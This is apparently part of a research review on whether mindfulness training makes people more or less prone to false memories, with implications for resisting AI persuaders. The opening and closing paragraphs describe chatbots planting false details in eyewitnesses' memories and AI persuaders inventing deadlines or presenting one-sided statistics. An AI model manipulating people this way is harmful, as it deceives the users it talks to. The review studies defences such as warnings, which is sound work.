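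None of these experiments tested a way to protect people from an AI chatbot that plants false details in conversation. Chan and colleagues recommend research on explicit warnings, and their own design could be used for it. Researchers could warn some witnesses before the chatbot's questions, warn others afterwards about the specific false details, and let a third group reread notes made straight after the video. They would also need to ask about true details, to check that the warnings didn't just make witnesses doubt everything.

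## Mindfulness practice

Mindfulness training teaches people to notice what they see, feel and think without judging it. This could help them resist false claims by sharpening their attention and calming their emotions, or make them more vulnerable by making them less likely to check where a thought came from. The best-known experiments found more false memories after a 15-minute mindfulness exercise, but a larger and more careful trial found no effect. No human or AI argued with the people who had practised mindfulness in these trials, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI persuasion.

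### Closer attention and weaker checks

Jon Kabat-Zinn, who pioneered the use of mindfulness in medicine, defined it as paying attention "on purpose, in the present moment, and non-judgmentally". *Mindfulness and false memories* (Ayache, Abichou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the word can mean either a temporary state that people reach through meditation or a lasting trait. Researchers measure the trait with questionnaires, which people can answer without ever having meditated. To bring on the state, researchers usually play beginners a recording with instructions to focus on their breathing and return to it whenever their mind drifts.

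Mindfulness practice could plausibly protect people in several ways. People who pay closer attention to an event should remember more details to compare with a later suggestion. People who notice that they are afraid without acting on it may be harder to rush into a decision. *Impacts of Mindfulness Meditation on Episodic Memory* (Metres and Nyhus, 2025), a review of 26 papers, cites evidence that training improves attention and working memory. Better working memory might help people act on a warning, as it did in the word-list research.

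*Increased False-Memory Susceptibility Following Mindfulness Meditation* (Wilson, Mickes and colleagues, 2015) makes the case that mindfulness can do harm by making people more prone to false memories. People can often tell that they only imagined something because they remember the mental work of imagining it. Suppose a woman reads "garbage, waste, rubbish" and the word "trash" comes to mind. If she thinks about how the words are connected, she may later remember doing so and recognize that "trash" was her own idea. If she instead lets the thought pass without working on it, as mindfulness teaches, she may not remember producing the word and may believe that she read it.

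Better attention alone could also increase false memories. The more fully people take in a list of related words, the more strongly the list may bring the missing word to mind. Ayache and colleagues cite research in which people falsely recognised fewer missing words if they had less attention to spare while studying. They also note that people with Alzheimer's disease form fewer false memories of this kind, so having more of them doesn't always mean having a worse memory. If this explanation is right, mindfulness should increase both correct and false memories.

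### More false memories after 15 minutes

Wilson and colleagues ran three experiments with students in California. In the first, 153 students listened to either a 15-minute breathing exercise or a recording that told them to think about whatever came to mind. They then studied one list of 15 words related to "trash", a word that was not on the list. In the breathing group, 39% recalled seeing "trash", compared with 20% of the other group (p = .014). Both groups correctly recalled about seven words. The result depends on one word, which is a narrow basis for a conclusion about memory.

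In the second experiment, 140 students studied six lists, listened to one of the same two recordings, and then studied six different lists. On the second set, the mindfulness group falsely recalled 34% of the missing words and the mind-wandering group 26% (p = .025). Correct recall was again almost equal, at 46% and 45%.

In the third experiment, the researchers could separate memory from a readiness to say "yes". They showed 215 students 100 words and then tested them on a mix of those words and closely associated new ones, such as "shoe" for someone who had seen "foot". The students did this before the breathing exercise and again, with different words, after it.

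| | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Studied words correctly called old | 72% | 71% |
| New words wrongly called old | 20% | 25% |
| *d′* (discernment) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| *c* (response bias) | 0.15 | 0.085 |

The fall in *d′* means that students got worse at telling studied words from new ones. If they had only become more willing to say "old", they would also have said it for more of the studied words, but they didn't.

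The smaller fall in *c* could come from the same loss of discernment rather than a slight shift towards saying "old". When people accept more new words but the same number of studied ones, *d′* falls by the whole change in z(*F*) and *c* by half of it. A rise in *F* from 20% to 25% increases z(*F*) by about 0.17. That alone would lower *d′* by about 0.17 and *c* by about 0.085, close to the reported falls of 0.18 and 0.065. Wilson and colleagues caution that a change in measured bias doesn't prove that people adopted a different strategy.

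It is less clear that the breathing exercise caused the loss, because everyone in the third experiment did it and there was no control group. Students may have done worse on the second test because they were tired, or because the first 100 words interfered with their memory of the next 100.

### Correct and false memories together

In 2016, the psychologist Eyal Rosenstreich published two smaller experiments that used the same kind of word list. In one, 29 college students practised mindfulness for five weeks while 22 others stayed on a waiting list. In the other, 21 students had one 30-minute mindfulness session and 19 let their minds wander.

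Mindfulness increased both recognition of words on the lists and false recognition of the missing words that the lists were designed to suggest. It had no effect on spontaneous false memories, which the lists were not designed to provoke. Those errors should also have increased if people had simply said "yes" more often. The pattern fits the idea that people took in the lists more fully and so thought of the missing words more strongly. However, the experiments had only 40 and 51 students, so they could have missed a moderate rise in spontaneous false memories.

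These results differ from those of Wilson and colleagues, who found no improvement in correct memory. Both teams found more false memories after mindfulness, but these results suggest that the increase was a side effect of better learning, while Wilson's suggest that memory simply became less accurate.

### A larger trial with a neutral task

The strongest test of the original claim is Sherman and Grange's *Exploring the impact of mindfulness on false-memory susceptibility* (2020). They randomly assigned people to a 15-minute mindfulness recording, a mind-wandering recording or join-the-dots puzzles, and analysed results from 287 participants. They published their plan before collecting data, and neither they nor their assistants knew each person's group during testing. Each person studied 12 lists instead of one, recalled each list straight away and took a recognition test at the end.

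| | Mindfulness | Mind-wandering | Join-the-dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words recalled | 51% | 53% | 51% |
| Missing words falsely recalled | 37% | 37% | 33% |
| Studied words recognised | 74% | 78% | 74% |
| Missing words falsely recognised | 73% | 73% | 75% |
| Words from unseen lists falsely recognised | 12% | 13% | 12% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The false recall data were about 9.5 times as likely if the exercises had no effect as if they had one. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect a quarter smaller than the one in Wilson and colleagues' first experiment, so a weak effect is still possible.

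Sherman and Grange did not report *d′* or *c*, but their averages give rough values. For telling studied words from words on unseen lists, *d′* is about 1.8 after mindfulness, 1.9 after mind-wandering and 1.8 after the puzzles. The values of *c*, in the same order, are about 0.27, 0.18 and 0.27. The mindfulness group therefore looks almost identical to the puzzle group on both measures. For telling studied words from the missing ones, *d′* is close to zero in every group, because nearly everyone mistook the missing words for studied ones.

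One unplanned analysis does support Wilson and colleagues. Across all three groups, people who reported a more mindful state after their task had slightly more false memories. But Sherman and Grange ran 20 such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the relevant p-values were between .015 and .045, so they treat the result as tentative.

Two earlier experiments did not find an increase in false memories. One compared mindfulness, mind-wandering and puzzles. Metres and Nyhus count it as evidence that mindfulness reduces false memories, but this overstates the result, because false recall fell in every group and did not differ between them. In the other experiment, with 202 people, warning participants about the missing words reduced false memories, while the mindfulness exercise made no difference.

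### Mind-wandering as a comparison

Researchers chose mind-wandering as a comparison because it seems to be a normal state and the opposite of mindfulness. Sherman and Grange checked whether it was the opposite by giving people a questionnaire about their state of mind before and after each task. Mindfulness scores rose 15.8 points after the mindfulness recording and 12.8 after the mind-wandering recording, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores hardly changed after the puzzles.

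The likely reason is that both recordings ask beginners to sit quietly and observe what comes to mind. Beginners also drift off a lot when they try to focus on breathing. Still, the mindfulness recording made people more aware of their bodies, and the mind-wandering recording produced more thoughts unrelated to the task.

If mindfulness and mind-wandering are similar states, comparing them is more likely to hide an effect of mindfulness than to create one. Studies that found no effect would then be less convincing if they compared mindfulness only with mind-wandering. The similarity would not explain why Wilson and colleagues found a difference.

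In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, the mind-wandering group remembered as many real words as the mindfulness group, so their minds probably weren't wandering much by the time the words appeared. If they had been, the group would have taken in fewer words and could have been less likely to falsely remember the missing one. The mindfulness group would then have looked worse even if meditation had no effect.

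The second of those experiments may not answer this objection. False recall rose after mindfulness and stayed level after mind-wandering, but everyone studied one set of lists in the first half and another in the second. Sherman and Grange point out that the words in the later lists were only about half as likely to bring the missing word to mind. False recall should therefore have fallen if the recordings had no effect, so staying level might mean that mind-wandering also increased false memories. The experiment shows that the two recordings had different effects, but without a third group it can't show how either compares with doing nothing special.

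A neutral task avoids some of these problems, but it is still an imperfect comparison. In the trial by Sherman and Grange, people who did puzzles reported more distracting thoughts about their performance than people in the other two groups. A waiting list is an even weaker comparison, because people who have spent five weeks on a course may try harder on the test.

### Pictures, styles of meditation and timing

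Ayache and colleagues moved the test from word lists to a virtual town. They asked 44 students who didn't practise meditation to walk past stalls that each sold one kind of item, such as fruit, clothes or musical instruments, with the most typical example missing. Before the walk, half listened to a 15-minute mindfulness recording and half to a story.

The two groups had equal rates of false recall (9%) and did not differ significantly in false recognition. The mindfulness group scored slightly higher on A′, a measure of discernment where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect (0.77 compared with 0.73, p = .02). Response bias was almost the same in both groups. On its face, this is a small improvement in memory, the opposite of what Wilson and colleagues found.

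However, the evidence for this improvement is weak. The mindfulness group spent about 79 seconds longer in the town, which gave them more time to study the stalls. The researchers adjusted for this, but such adjustments are rarely perfect in a group of 44. Their statistical test also seems to have treated each person's four scores as if they came from different people, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

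Different kinds of meditation might affect memory differently. Focused attention involves concentrating on one thing, usually breathing, while open monitoring involves watching whatever thoughts, feelings and sensations arise. In *The Influence of Focused Attention and Open Monitoring Mindfulness Meditation States*, Bitton, Chatburn and Immink (2023) expected focused attention to reduce false memories and open monitoring to increase them. They gave 34 beginners three word lists, had each person do one kind of meditation for eight minutes, then gave them three more lists.

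False recall rose from 20% to 49% overall, and the two meditation styles did not differ significantly. The study had no group without meditation, so the increase may reflect the second round of testing. Each test also had only three missing words, so one error changed a person's score by 33 percentage points.

The increase also depended on which lists people studied first. With one order, false recall rose from 37% to 51%, which could be chance. Among the 17 people who had the other order, it rose from 2% to 47%. The 2% was a single error, and tests like this usually produce false memories about half the time, so the unusually low starting point probably explains much of the overall rise. In a final recognition test, people did no worse on the lists they had studied after meditating than on those they had studied before.

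The timing of meditation may matter more than its style. Metres and Nyhus describe an experiment in which 228 people studied words, then either meditated or solved multiplication problems. Those who meditated falsely recognised fewer words they hadn't studied, but they were also less willing to say they had seen any word before. In four other experiments with 369 people in total, three minutes of meditation reduced false recognition when people meditated just before the test, but not when they meditated before studying the words.

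Meditation could reduce false memories by making people more cautious about what they say they recognise, without improving their memory. Wendt, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Using a False Memory Paradigm to Understand the Cognitive Effects of Meditation*, compared a body scan, in which people turn their attention to one part of the body after another, with breathing meditation and mind-wandering. According to Metres and Nyhus, the 120 participants showed no differences in immediate recall. A day later, those who had done the body scan falsely recognised fewer words that had not been on the list, but also correctly recognised fewer words that had.

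### Weeks of practice

Most of these experiments tested beginners after a single session, so the results are a poor guide to what months of practice might do. Some beginners find meditation tiring. In Ayache and colleagues' experiment, the mindfulness group rated their sleepiness at 64 out of 100, compared with 41 for the group that listened to a story.

The few studies of longer training disagree. Rosenstreich found more false memories after five weeks of training. Nyhus and colleagues studied a four-week course with 40 people, and those who took it became better at remembering where information came from than people on a waiting list. This is the most encouraging result for source monitoring, but because the comparison group was a waiting list, it is hard to tell whether the benefit came from meditation or from taking any course.

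Metres and Nyhus also describe a study of 48 adolescents that tested memory of an event instead of a word list, which is closer to eyewitness research. Half took an eight-week mindfulness programme and half a programme on social and emotional skills. When an interviewer later asked them about the event, the mindfulness group were less accurate.

Another study asked beginners to listen to either a meditation or a podcast for 13 minutes a day. Recognition memory improved in the meditation group after eight weeks, but not after four. Of the 76 participants, 34 dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually motivated.

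Experienced meditators sometimes do better on memory tests. In one comparison, 25 long-term practitioners wrongly recognised fewer pictures than 23 people of similar age who had never meditated. But people who choose to meditate for years probably differ from others in many ways, such as health or patience, so the comparison doesn't show that meditation improved their memory.

### Negative news and false news

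*The effect of mindfulness intervention on internet negative news perception and processing* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested whether mindfulness changes how people react to the news. Participants in China read alarming articles about climate change. Over the next 14 days, one group practiced mindfulness for ten minutes a day, another spent the same time on an unrelated intonation exercise, and a third did nothing. Participants then read the same articles again. Of the 81 people recruited for the trial, 46 completed it.

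Negative emotions fell from 17.9 to 15.1 on the researchers' scale in the mindfulness group and rose from 14.8 to 18.0 in the group that practised intonation. The mindfulness group started higher, so part of its fall may be a return towards the average. The trial is therefore modest evidence that regular mindfulness practice reduces the distress caused by upsetting news.

Yang and colleagues did not measure whether people believed the articles, could tell accurate reports from false ones or changed their opinions. They did use a timed sorting task to measure how readily people linked words such as "drought" with positive or negative words, and found no significant difference between the groups. The articles were adapted from real news, so even a fall in belief would not have shown that people had become better at rejecting falsehoods.

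*Can you be Mindful?* (Rodrigo, Arakpogun and colleagues, 2022) provides even less evidence, although its subtitle refers to the "effectiveness" of mindfulness against fake news about COVID-19. The paper is based on interviews with 21 social media users about how false stories spread and why people believe them. None of them took a mindfulness course or judged headlines before and after one. Rodrigo and colleagues argue that mindful people evaluate new information better because they are more sensitive to their surroundings. This hypothesis is reasonable, but interviews can't test it.

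For the undergraduate thesis *Mental health factors and belief in true versus fake COVID-19 news headlines*, Dukuye asked 200 people to judge the accuracy of 20 headlines and fill in questionnaires on mindfulness, self-compassion, rumination and other aspects of mental health. These traits were weakly associated with belief in both true and false headlines, but not with the ability to tell them apart. Only cognitive reflection was correlated with that ability.

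This suggests that mindfulness is linked at most to a difference in response bias. The study measured people's existing traits, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from training.

Questionnaire studies of memory are no clearer. Metres and Nyhus describe one in which 60 people studied and recognised words in Chinese or English. More mindful people remembered better when the language stayed the same between study and test, and worse when it changed. In another study of 68 people, those who judged their own thoughts and feelings less made fewer false alarms. That seems to contradict the idea that a non-judging attitude causes false memories, although not criticising one's thoughts is different from not working on them.

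### Predictions for an AI persuader

None of these results shows how mindfulness would affect a conversation with an AI persuader. Even if mindfulness does increase errors on word lists, that is weak evidence that it would make people more susceptible to chatbots that plant false details, such as the one that questioned people about a robbery, because people who make many word-list errors are no more likely than others to accept misleading suggestions.

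Wilson and colleagues' explanation also predicts a different mistake, in which people confuse their own thoughts with things they saw. A witness who confuses a chatbot's claim with a video is mixing up two outside sources, and remembering one's own mental work helps less in telling those apart. The explanation would be more relevant if the chatbot got the witness to picture the false detail, because the witness would then have created the mental image.

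The effect on emotions is slightly more promising. Someone who has learned to notice fear without acting on it might cope better with a chatbot that invents a deadline or warns of disaster. But AI persuaders have relied mainly on factual claims, and a calm person could still miss that a fluent list of statistics was wrong or one-sided.

Mindfulness could also make people argue back more or less. Close attention might help someone notice that a chatbot has avoided their question. But someone used to watching thoughts come and go might notice an objection and let it pass without arguing. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to mindfulness, a neutral task or a short warning before an AI argues for true and false answers, and then measuring both *d′* and *c*.

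For now, the warning is the better bet, because brief warnings have already reduced an AI's influence on political opinions.
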